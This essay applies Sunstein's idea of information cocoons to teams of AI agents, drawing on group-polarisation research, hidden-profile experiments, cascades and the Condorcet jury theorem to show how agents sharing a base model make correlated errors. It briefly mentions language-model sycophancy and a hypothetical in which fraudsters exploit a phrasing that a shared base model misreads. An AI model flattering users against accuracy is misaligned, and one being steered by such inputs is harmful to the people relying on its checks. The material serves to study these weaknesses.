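# Information cocoons and shared error in teams of AI agents

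## What an information cocoon is, and how the idea extends to AI agents

An information cocoon is a setting in which people hear only what they choose to hear and what comforts them. The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Infotopia*, a book about how groups pool, or fail to pool, what their members know. Sunstein worried first about people who read the news online, and later about companies and governments. Organisations have begun to hand work to teams of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, and these teams raise a related worry. Their members can all be narrow in the same way because they run on similar models, read the same pages or copy one another.

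In a hypothetical case, a charity drafts a report on flood risk and has five agents check the facts. One sentence gives 1953 as the year of the river's worst flood. The right year is 1935, but the report's writer copied the date from a popular local-history website where the last two digits are reversed. Each agent looks up the flood, finds the same website and marks the sentence as confirmed, so the charity's editor receives five confirmations that all rely on one web page.

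Whether those agents are in a cocoon depends on which part of Sunstein's idea is essential to it. Nobody in the story wanted comfort.

### From the Daily Me to *Infotopia*

The idea of an information cocoon began as an argument against a prediction. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a technologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined a newspaper delivered as data. In the passage, which Elon University keeps in a collection of forecasts, a software "interface agent" would read every newspaper and news wire, catch every broadcast and write a summary for a single reader, in "an edition of one". Negroponte called this the Daily Me, and did not expect anyone to rely on it entirely. Another entry at Elon University describes a "Daily Us", which would include the crossword and advertised bargains, and have a knob for turning personalisation up or down.

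Sunstein thought people might keep their news heavily filtered. *Republic.com* (2001) treated the Daily Me, a newspaper tailored to each reader, as a danger to democracy, and Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, made the same case in brief. Someone who reads a city newspaper comes across stories about Germany or about crime in Los Angeles without looking for them. Perfect control over the news removes such accidents. Given enough options, many people will pick material that makes them comfortable or that comes from people like themselves, and society splits into groups that no longer follow the same events. Discussion inside each group then tends to push it further the way it already leaned. The philosopher Thomas Nagel titled his review of *Republic.com* *Information Cocoons*, so the phrase was part of the argument some years before *Infotopia* defined it.

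*Infotopia* shifts the idea of the cocoon to groups, by which Sunstein means any collection of people, from a trade union or a university faculty to a company, a legislature or a nation. He argues that a company that makes itself a cocoon is unlikely to thrive, because nobody inside properly challenges its decisions. Political leaders may enjoy being surrounded by people who agree with them, but it leads them to make serious mistakes. Sunstein traces the case for the Iraq war, the collapse of Enron and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to leaders and groups of this kind. One of the book's epigraphs, from the US Senate's intelligence committee, describes how the intelligence agencies failed to test their assumptions about Iraq. They had formal procedures for doing so, including red teams and devil's advocates, but did not use them because they took it for granted that Iraq had active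 weapons programmes.

Ethan Zuckerman, a founder of a blogging community meant to show readers unfamiliar perspectives, noticed the change when he reviewed the book. Its cocoons are firms and governments that avoid uncomfortable truths, whereas *Republic.com* had worried about individuals who immerse themselves in sympathetic media. The version about organizations is more useful for AI teams, because agents have a job to do, can reach the facts they need, and can still get the answer wrong. Their failure to understand one another would matter little for democracy, since they are not citizens.

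### Missing voices and distrusted voices

People often use "cocoon" interchangeably with several overlapping terms, the best known of which is "filter bubble". The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined it in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) for the private universe of information that search engines and social networks build around each user. In Pariser's opening example, two friends with similar politics searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill; one got news and the other got investment information. Pariser stressed that each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it and never chose to enter it. The last point fits poorly with Sunstein's definition, in which people choose for themselves. Sunstein later moved towards Pariser's view, writing in *The Daily Me*, the opening chapter of *#Republic* (2017), that people no longer need to design a Daily Me because companies such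 as Facebook and Google are already doing it for them.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant sources, often by accident. In Nguyen's example, a person's friends are all reliable professors of aesthetics, so the person keeps up with opera and ballet but misses the country's slide into fascism. Every friend is trustworthy, but the network covers too little. An echo chamber is a community that has taught its members to distrust outsiders. Members may hear the other side every day and still discount it. Exposure to the missing evidence can therefore pop a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

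A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble that technology produces. Sunstein's cocoon is roughly an epistemic bubble that people stay in because it is pleasant. Some recent work drops this motive. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* (2026), for example, uses "information cocoon" for a user's narrowed surroundings, whether algorithms, friends or the user's own choices narrowed them. This looser sense is much easier to apply to software.

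In Nguyen's terms, the five fact-checkers are in an epistemic bubble. If they were given the parish records from 1935, they would have a chance of correcting the date. If their instructions told them to treat the history website as authoritative and everything else as unreliable, they would be closer to an echo chamber, and the parish records might not help. Nguyen also describes the mistake the charity's editor is about to make, using Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident of the headline with every copy.

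### Whether people really live in cocoons

One objection to these ideas is that most people don't seem to live this way. In *Filter bubble*, the media researcher Axel Bruns (2019) reviewed the evidence and found very little sign of users sealed off from other views. Three studies from 2018 compared what people with different interests saw in Google's search or news results, and all three found substantial overlap. In a Pew survey before the 2016 American presidential election, only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. Bruns argues that people keep encountering other views because they join these platforms for sport, family and hobbies as well as politics.

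Bruns allows for exceptions at the extremes, such as anti-vaccination activists and followers of Germany's far-right AfD party. But isolation is weak even there. Readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the New York Times or similar outlets.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The Pew figures record only what people believe about their friends' politics. Bruns also complains that neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined their terms clearly, so researchers had to bring their own definitions and their results are hard to compare. That is a reason for some caution about negative results too. Still, Sunstein has conceded a good deal. In *The Daily Me*, Sunstein grants that many people dislike echo chambers and that most browsing happens on mainstream sites, and writes that the book's central claims "are not empirical" and concern ideals.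 In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Sunstein declined to say that people are now more isolated from diversity than they were. Appealing to ideals is a reasonable defence of a work of political philosophy, but it isn't much help to anyone who wants to know when a group will make mistakes.

If Bruns is right, cocoons are rare among the general public, and the internet is mostly not to blame for those that exist. It would still be true that a group that hears only what suits it will make errors it could have avoided. Bruns's evidence is about how often ordinary media users are in that position, so it tells us little about boardrooms or cabinets and even less about AI agents. Most people stay out of cocoons because, outside the media they use, they talk to colleagues, relatives and people they meet by chance. An agent checking a flood report has only the text that its designer and its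 tools give it, so it can easily end up in a cocoon.

Bruns also argues that if there is a filter, it is mainly in people's heads, because they see the same news as everyone else but interpret it through the views they already hold. Similarly, agents that share a language model might read widely and still misread what they find in the same way.

### Models, agents and teams

A language model is a large neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. This training gives it enough knowledge and skill to answer questions and follow instructions. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as a language model together with the software that lets it act, including tools, a memory, and ways of sending and receiving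 messages. Many agents work in a loop. The model produces a plan, the software carries out a step such as a web search and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step.

An agent's base model is the underlying model it runs on, and several agents can share one. The five fact-checkers might be one model run five times with different instructions. A designer can also give each agent a persona, such as a sceptical editor or a local historian. This changes only the instructions, so agents with different personas can still have the same base model.

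A team is several agents that pass their outputs to one another or to something that combines them. Reid and colleagues describe some common arrangements. In one, a central agent divides the job among specialists and assembles their results. In another, a "swarm" of agents works on a shared problem, with a lot of conversation and no leader. The charity's team could take either form, or it could be simpler, with five agents that never communicate and an editor who counts their ticks.

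### Carrying the idea across

In Sunstein's cocoon, the person inside selects the information, while in Pariser's bubble a company's algorithm does. For an AI team, the selection is mostly made by the designer, who picks the base model, the search tool, the documents and the instructions. The agents choose within those limits. The five fact-checkers could in principle have searched anywhere, but five copies of one model are likely to write much the same query, and a search engine will return much the same results for each. The parish records were therefore left out without anyone deciding to exclude them.

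The two cases also differ in what is missing. Sunstein's citizens lose touch with opinions they dislike, while a team that checks facts loses whatever would have exposed its mistake. This may be a question that no member asks, such as whether the date fits the age of the bridge that the flood destroyed, so a team can miss the mistake even with every relevant file open.

The agents in a team are badly placed to notice any of this because they usually cannot see how the others reached their answers, just as Pariser's users cannot see the criteria that shape their search results. If the third agent receives only the word "confirmed" from the first two, it cannot tell that they used the same website. The team's designer can read the logs, find one address listed five times and send the agents to other sources, a far greater degree of control than anyone has over a cabinet that talks only to its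 friends. The logs are less useful when the mistake comes from the base model, because an agent that answers from its training leaves no web address behind.

Sunstein, in Nieman Reports' *Enclave Extremism and Journalism’s Brave New World*, called cocoons "comfortable spaces in which people can reinforce their own convictions". Agents also seem to reinforce their beliefs, though not for comfort. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on how claims spread among agents. Whether an agent adopted a claim depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability, and the agent's persona and prior beliefs. These factors all appeared to act through how well the claim fit what the agent already held. In whole populations, an established belief was harder to dislodge than it would have been to prevent. If this holds for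 working teams, correcting the flood date after five agents have exchanged confirmations will be harder than catching the error when the first agent looks it up.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The explanation doesn't require agents to seek comfort. Reid and colleagues warn that words like "planning" and "reasoning" are convenient descriptions of an agent's output and don't imply a human-like mind, and the same goes for "comfort". The nearest counterpart is probably sycophancy, a tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are dealing with, even when this makes them less accurate. Much of the difficulty with human cocoons is persuading proud or frightened people to listen to bad news, but with agents, changing their instructions may be enough. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* found that giving an agent a simple prior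 belief could move it anywhere between readily accepting social input and never accepting it. Making agents reject all social input would create something like Nguyen's echo chamber.

The designer makes the selection, so the motive for narrowness is also the designer's, and it is usually practical. Reid and colleagues note that making agents different costs money and gives up the advantages of standard parts, such as easier maintenance and more predictable behaviour. Designers therefore usually use one base model for everything. People who choose a cocoon bear at least some responsibility for what they fail to hear, but it makes little sense to blame the fact-checkers, because the designer chose for them.

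The most serious difference is that agents can be alike even when nobody has filtered their information. Sunstein's account is about what reaches people, but this problem starts before any information reaches the agents. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a bank's fraud-detection system with five specialised agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a turn of phrase that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The standard cure for an epistemic bubble, supplying the missing information, would not help because no document is missing. Using different base models does not guarantee different errors either, because developers train many of them on overlapping text and by similar methods. How similar their errors are has to be measured.

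Cocoons and shared models also have opposite effects on a society. Sunstein feared that people would split into many groups, each uniform inside and drifting away from the others. Someone in another group may still have the right answer, but people have to talk to them to learn it. If every charity, newspaper and ministry checks its facts with the same model, there may be no other group to ask. *Republic.com* called for shared experience as well as unplanned encounters, but Sunstein surely did not have this much shared experience in mind.

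This is partly why most AI research on the problem uses other words. "Monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, and "homogenisation" means that views or outputs become less varied. Reid and colleagues distinguish "monoculture collapse", in which similar agents fail together on the same input, from "conformity bias", in which agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors as they communicate. The charity could suffer from either. Five agents that never communicate can all report 1953 because they are copies of one model and search in the same way. Or four of them might find the right date in the parish records, then change their answers after reading a confident message from the fifth.

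## How like-minded human groups amplify their errors

A human fact-checker who found 1935 in the parish records might also drop it after a confident colleague says 1953. Sunstein's theory of why groups fail is largely about such cases. He gives the fullest account in *Group Judgments* (2005), a law review article published the year before *Infotopia*. It mostly deals with questions of fact that have right answers, because on those it is possible to tell when a group is wrong.

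### Why people keep quiet

Sunstein blames two things, the first being that people treat what others say as evidence. If most of a committee believes a bridge is safe, that is some evidence that it is, so an engineer with a private doubt may reasonably decide the doubt is mistaken and not raise it. The second is social pressure. An engineer who is certain the committee is wrong may still say nothing, because speaking up risks ridicule or an angry boss.

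The philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out conditions for good discussion: everyone takes part as an equal, everyone is sincere, and only the better argument has any force. Sunstein replies that a group could meet all of these conditions and still blunder, because sincere people listen to one another and adjust their views to what others seem to know. He adds that people also have a reason to stay silent, because someone who discloses an awkward fact bears all the harm of doing so, while everyone shares the benefit of a better decision. People with low status probably feel these pressures most, and they do speak less and have less influence.

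Sunstein describes a 1938 experiment by the psychologist Robert Thorndike that suggests how strongly majorities influence groups. About 1,200 people answered true-or-false questions on subjects such as poetry, geography and politics, first alone and then in groups of four to six. When most of a group started with the right answer, the group moved towards the majority 79% of the time. When most started with the wrong answer, it still did so 56% of the time. Groups got 66% of questions right and individuals 62%, so discussion helped a little, but much less than it would have if people had followed whoever knew the answer.

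### Amplified errors

Sunstein argues that group discussion often makes mistakes worse instead of correcting them, which he calls "some garbage in, much garbage out". Misleading pretrial publicity sways juries more than it does individual jurors. Groups are also more overconfident than individuals, and more likely to continue with a failing plan, particularly when members identify strongly with the group.

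The most informative of these results concerns conjunction errors, in which people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Groups made more of these errors than individuals did when the errors were common among individuals, and fewer when they were rare. Majority voting can explain part of this. If five people each have an independent 70% chance of making an error and vote without talking, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem. Discussion can add to the effect, because people who see most of their colleagues give the same wrong answer may take that as evidence that the answer is right.

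Research supports the claim that groups tend to magnify a bias that most of their members already have. Saying that groups amplify errors in general slightly overstates the evidence. Groups are slightly less prone than individuals to hindsight bias. They also correct people's habit of assuming that everyone shares their tastes, because other members can say that they don't. Sunstein writes that amplification is about as likely as correction.

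### Hidden profiles

A group can also fail when its members reason well but the facts are badly distributed among them. Stasser and Titus (1985) give an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Three people must choose between A and B, and there are seven equally good points in favour of A and four in favour of B. Each person knows all four points for B but only three for A, one that everyone knows and two that no one else knows. Each therefore prefers B. If they told one another everything, A would win by seven to four. Psychologists call a task like this a hidden profile.

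Stasser and Titus ran a larger version with students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate was described by sixteen facts. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and each candidate had four bad points. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. In a third set of groups, members read the same slanted selection about A, but half of each group read material that favoured B and the other half read material that favoured C. The researchers expected this disagreement to make members examine the facts more thoroughly. In every group, the four members had all the facts between them, and the researchers warned them that other members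 might know things they didn't.

| What members read | Members favouring A before discussion | Members favouring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial facts, all slanted towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial facts, half slanted towards B and half towards C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion helped people who had already read all the facts, but it didn't increase support for A among people who had read only some of them. Sunstein stresses that support for A fell, but the falls amount to about four people out of 84 and three out of 72, so it is safer to say that discussion did no good. The clearer change was in support for B, which rose from 61% to 75% in the groups whose members all leaned that way. Disagreement between supporters of B and C didn't help A either. Only seven of the 38 groups with partial facts chose A, and each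 happened to include at least two people who had favoured A from the start.

Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases in what people bring up. People mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. After discussing the candidates, students who had been given only some of the facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, though most of them had already read those points.

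Social pressure makes the problem worse. In work that Sunstein reviews, low-status members became more reluctant as the discussion went on to repeat a fact that only they knew. Listeners also rated speakers as more competent after hearing them say things the listeners already knew, so people may have to repeat familiar information to gain credibility before they share something new.

Sharing more facts can improve a group's decision, but it may not be enough. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on the facts everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed information that not everyone had at the start. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt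 gave people partial information about job candidates and then a record of a discussion in which every fact came out. People still hardly ever found the best candidate. They seem to judge new facts by how well those facts fit the preference they have already formed, which is close to Bruns's idea that the filter is in people's heads.

Disagreement before the discussion may help after all. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose a new professor. The groups paid more attention to unshared facts when a minority began with a different preference. This is hard to reconcile with the result from the American students, though a group can pay attention to a fact without making a better choice because of it.

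All of these experimenters arranged the facts to mislead the group. Nobody knows how often the facts in a real company or ministry are arranged that way, so the experiments are better evidence of how groups handle a hidden profile than of how often they face one.

### Cascades

In an informational cascade, people announce their conclusions one after another, and later speakers ignore their own evidence for sensible reasons. In the standard example, a researcher picks one of two urns at random. Urn A contains two white balls and one dark ball, and Urn B contains one white ball and two dark balls. People take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think the researcher picked. They hear the earlier guesses but don't see the balls that others drew.

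Ann goes first and draws white. White is twice as likely to come from A, so she says A and has a two-thirds chance of being right. Ben can tell that Ann drew white. If he also draws white, the odds on A rise to four to one. If he draws dark, the two balls cancel out and he has no reason to prefer either urn. Suppose that people in this position trust their own ball. Ben says A, so Carla can work out that both balls were white. She should say A whatever she draws, because even if her ball is dark, there are two white balls against one dark and the odds are still two to one on A.

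From Carla onward, private signals no longer affect the guesses. Carla says A whatever she draws, so Dev, who is next, learns nothing about her ball from her guess. That leaves him in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. Even if a thousand more people drew mostly dark balls, they would all say A.

Cascades start on the right answer more often than the wrong one. The first two people both draw the misleading colour one time in nine and the helpful colour four times in nine. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. One cascade in five is therefore wrong. People late in a long queue are right about 80% of the time, compared with 67% if they guessed alone, so it makes sense for each of them to follow the others. But making the queue longer never raises accuracy above 80%. If eleven people showed one another the balls they had drawn and went with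 the majority colour, they would be right 88% of the time, and a bigger group would do better still.

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran this game for money, and Sunstein reports that cascades formed in more than 71% of rounds. In one round, the first two balls pointed to A and the next four pointed to B. All six people guessed A, but the urn was B. When Angela Hung and Charles Plott later repeated the experiment, people in Ben's position whose ball contradicted the first guess went along with that guess only about 11% of the time.

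Hung and Plott then changed the payments so that a correct guess earned 25 cents and a guess that matched the majority earned 75 cents, with equivalent fines for guessing wrong or differing from the majority. With these payments, 72% went along with a guess that their own ball contradicted, and cascades appeared in nearly 97% of rounds. In one round, ten people in a row said A, although seven of them had drawn balls that pointed to B, the right answer. Sunstein calls it a reputational cascade when people go along with others to keep those others' good opinion.

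Unlike people in a normal meeting, players in the game cannot say what they drew. In a meeting, Dev could ask Carla what she drew, and the cascade would end. The danger is greatest where people pass on a verdict without the reasons for it, as when one fact-checker tells the next only that a date is "confirmed".

### Group polarisation

After a discussion, groups tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, a pattern called group polarisation. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, gives the example of people who oppose the minimum wage and oppose it more after talking to one another. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a test that Sunstein (2009) dates to 2005. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city in Colorado, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative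 action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three topics, Boulder's groups became more liberal on average and Colorado Springs's groups became more conservative, which widened the gap between the two cities. Views within groups also became less varied.

The experiment had only 63 participants, but Sunstein cites hundreds of other studies, from more than a dozen countries, that found polarisation. The experiment can't show that anybody made a mistake. As Sunstein acknowledges, polarisation is an improvement if a group was already leaning towards the truth.

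The main explanation for polarisation is that members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for the side they already favour. In one version of Stasser and Titus's example, each of the three people knows three points for A and two for B, and the group as a whole again has seven points for A and four for B. When they share everything, they all end up with better reasons to prefer A, so they polarise by reasoning well. But a group that leans the wrong way gets a similar push further in that direction. Sunstein adds that people adjust their views to look good to the group, and that agreement makes people more confident, which makes them more extreme.

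In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. When jurors rated how severely to punish a defendant, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as polarisation predicts. When they set an award in dollars, however, the jury's figure was systematically higher than the median of its members' figures before discussion, apparently because a larger award is easier to argue for than a smaller one. Discussion also made awards more erratic. The members of a jury may agree with one another after talking even as the awards of different juries move further apart.

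Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, looked for the same polarisation among judges on the federal appeals court in Washington. When a panel was expected to dislike a government agency's reading of the law, it upheld that reading 62% of the time if its judges came from both parties, compared with 33% if they all came from one. He admits that there is "no smoking gun here". A lone judge from the other party might restrain the majority in ways that have nothing to do with polarisation.

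### Confidence without accuracy

Sunstein is most certain that discussion usually brings people's views closer together and makes them more confident. This happens whether or not the group is right. In one study, people judged whether others were lying. Their individual votes were 48% correct before discussion and about the same afterwards, and roughly as many people switched to a wrong answer as to a right one. On questions with definite answers, groups tend to do about as well as their average member or slightly better, but worse than their best member.

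Agreement has some value of its own, because people are more likely to accept a decision they had a part in. Sunstein thinks this may justify a slightly worse decision when the stakes are low. Acceptance has little value when a group is judging whether another country has weapons of mass destruction.

The Senate committee that examined the intelligence on Iraq accused the CIA of considering few alternatives, gathering information selectively and pressing people to conform. Sunstein thought the most important finding was that the agency failed to draw out and combine information its employees already had. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia similarly found that NASA pressed staff to follow a "party line" and made it hard for dissent to travel up the hierarchy.

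These cases illustrate the theory better than they test it, because the investigators already knew the outcomes and did not compare the CIA and NASA with agencies that had the same habits but got things right. It is also hard to tell which of Sunstein's two causes was at work, since analysts may stay silent either because they are afraid to object or because they assume everyone else knows better.

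### When discussion works

Sunstein accepts that a group usually needs only one member with the right answer when that answer is obvious once stated, and that groups tend to beat individuals at crosswords and brainteasers. How people see the task also matters. Groups trying to solve a murder mystery did far better when the experimenters said that the clues were enough to determine who was guilty than when they asked who was most likely to be guilty. Choosing a student president has no answer that is obvious once stated, and Stasser and Titus restricted their model to questions of judgement that no accepted logic can settle.

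Groups sometimes do better than individuals, although Sunstein's theory emphasises the opposite. The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan gave people two problems, guessing the mix of balls in an urn and setting interest rates to steer a simulated economy. On the urn problem, groups did modestly better, scoring 86.8 out of 100 on average compared with 83.7 for individuals, and the gap for interest rates was much the same. Neither the average member's skill nor the best member's explained how well a group did. Sunstein takes this to mean that the groups combined good points from different members.

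The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls are a more direct challenge. Fishkin brings together a varied sample of citizens, gives them balanced written material, has them discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and then asks each person's opinion. In England, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. On some questions in other polls, the majority view gained support, as would be expected with polarisation. For example, support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70% to 85%. But minority views sometimes gained support too, and the share who wanted divorce to be harder to get rose from 36% to 57%. Sunstein agrees that there was no systematic polarisation and suggests four reasons: the balanced material, the moderator, the mix of people and the absence of a group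 vote. Since the polls had all four features, they can't show which ones mattered.

Sunstein objects that Fishkin's polls show people changing their minds but don't show that they changed them for the better, because most of the questions had no agreed right answer. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the Colorado discussions. If those are evidence that talk can make people's views more extreme, Fishkin's polls are equally good evidence that it doesn't have to.

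Sunstein thinks some groups of like-minded people are worth keeping. *Deliberative Trouble?* points out that in mixed groups, high-status people talk more and have more influence, while others often hold back. When people with little voice elsewhere talk among themselves, which Sunstein calls enclave deliberation, they can develop ideas that a general debate would have suppressed. He thinks the civil rights movement, feminism, environmentalism and religious conservatism may all have benefited from this. A society with many enclaves also has more arguments to draw on, provided their members eventually talk to everyone else.

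Sunstein sees the danger in near-total isolation. Once people are cut off, their group can discredit whatever outsiders tell them, and he believes terrorist networks often work this way. This is very close to Nguyen's echo chamber. But members may find it hard to tell a useful enclave from a dangerous one. Sunstein thinks polarisation probably strengthened the movement against slavery, and he gives Nazism as an example of where it can also lead.

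## How much agreement among similar agents proves

Agreement makes people more confident, and it often should when those who agree reached their views separately. A patient who hears the same diagnosis from doctors at three different hospitals has good reason to believe it. But the charity's editor has five matching opinions that the river's worst flood came in 1953, and all five are wrong. Agreement deserves less weight the more often those who agree would be wrong together, and fairly simple mathematics shows how much difference this makes.

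### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the central result in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the voters are independent, which means that learning whether one of them is right gives no clue about whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one (counting only groups with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties). As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches 100%.

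In an example from Sunstein, if three people are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right 74% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters were each right just 51% of the time, the majority would be wrong about once in eight billion votes. Under Condorcet's conditions, each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands slightly more often on the truth, and with enough tosses even a tiny bias shows. When voters are usually wrong, as with the more common conjunction errors, the bias is towards the error, and the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

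No real electorate is anywhere near that reliable, so Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that something must be wrong with the theorem's assumptions, and they mainly blame the assumption that voters are independent. Voters can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and stops them from talking to one another. But the advisers all read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will miss the crash. They may also rely on the same faulty theory of how market prices move together. Even weather that gives them all a headache would make their errors coincide.

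The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021), by the same two philosophers, groups such common causes into shared evidence, shared ways of thinking, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. A secret ballot would stop the five fact-checkers from influencing one another, but they would still share the website and probably a base model.

### Whether the theorem survives dependence

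Sunstein acknowledges that people with similar training tend to see things the same way, but he says the theorem is "robust" to this kind of dependence, citing a 2002 article by William Bottom and colleagues. That is true for only some kinds of dependence, and a team of AI agents is likely to have the other kinds.

Krishna Ladha worked out much of the theory of correlated votes in the 1990s. Kaniovski (2008) reports in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that Ladha showed both parts of Condorcet's theorem hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a limit that gets stricter as the jury grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves more generally that a large group still finds the right answer as long as the average covariance between its members (a measure of how much their errors move together) shrinks as more people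 join.

A national electorate might meet that condition. People influence their friends and neighbours, but most pairs of voters have never met, and Pivato shows that the result still holds if social networks are sparse enough. Copies of one base model don't meet it, because each new copy is as similar to the existing ones as they are to one another. The average correlation therefore stays the same however many copies the designer adds.

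The theorem's more modest claim, that a group is more reliable than an individual, holds more widely than its claim that a large group is almost certain to be right. For example, Ladha and Sven Berg studied a model in which opinions spread by contagion. Pivato reports that the group in this model never approaches certainty but is still more reliable than one person. If Sunstein meant only that a majority usually does better than a single voter, he was probably right.

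Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a replacement theorem that allows for common causes. Questions can be sorted into types by their circumstances, so that everything the voters have in common is fixed within each type. The evidence is clear for some types and misleading for others. Within a type, the voters' remaining errors are independent, so the majority of a large group is almost always right on the clear questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. As the group grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share on which they favour neither side.

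Under this theorem, larger groups still do better than smaller ones only if a further condition holds: voters' chance of being right must be above 50% by any given margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. Suppose instead that agents are right 95% of the time on three-fifths of questions and 45% of the time on the rest. One agent is right 75% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 76% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 is right only about 60% of the time, because it gets nearly all of the harder questions wrong.

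Pivato also describes a result by Dietrich and Christian List. If all voters draw on a small set of unreliable sources, even an enormous number of voters cannot be more reliable than those sources. This closely fits the case of the fact-checkers, since a thousand more agents reading the same local-history website would still report 1953.

### Counting independent estimates

When agents estimate a number, it is possible to say how many independent agents a team is worth. Suppose that each estimate is right on average, that the errors all have the same variance (the average squared error), and that every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the classical formula for what happens when a team of n agents averages its estimates. The variance of the average is the variance of one estimate multiplied by

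r + (1 − r)/n.

The second term shrinks as agents join, and the first never does. If the errors were independent, the average of m estimates would have 1/m of the variance of one. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten agents at r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Adding more agents at that correlation can't raise the count above 2, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

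| Correlation between errors | 5 agents count as | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose the charity wants to know how high the river rose, and each agent's estimate is typically 10 centimetres out. Averaging ten independent estimates would cut the typical error to about 3 centimetres. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten cuts it only to 7.4, and even a million agents would leave it at about 7.1. At that correlation, the second agent removes a quarter of the original variance and the tenth removes about half a percent, so a designer with any sensible budget would stop well before ten. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents are only about as useful as nine independent ones.

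The assumption that estimates are right on average is important. If every agent reads a gauge that sits 20 centimetres too low, averaging won't remove that error, however large the team is, and a correlation calculated from how the estimates vary around their usual level won't reveal it. In Sunstein's human example, someone asks a crowd to guess how many jelly beans are in a jar of 800. If the person asking first mentions that many jars hold 500, the whole crowd will probably guess too low.

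### Five agents that agree

Most fact-checking ends in a verdict, so a useful example is a vote among five agents that answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 80% of the time.

If five agents each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, exactly three are right on 20.5% of questions, exactly four on 41.0% and all five on 32.8%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time. All five are wrong on 0.03% of questions, so when they are unanimous, their answer is right 99.9% of the time.

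Now suppose that all five agents fail together on 15% of questions, perhaps because their base model has absorbed a common misconception, and are independent on the other 85%. To keep its overall accuracy at 80%, each agent must be right 94.1% of the time on that 85%. The majority is right on nearly all of those questions and none of the rest, or 84.8% of all questions. All five agents are right on 62.8% of questions and all five are wrong on 15.0%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 80.7% of the time, barely more often than a single agent's answer.

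| Vote | Independent agents: how often | Independent agents: majority right | Shared failures: how often | Shared failures: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 80.7% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 99.98% |
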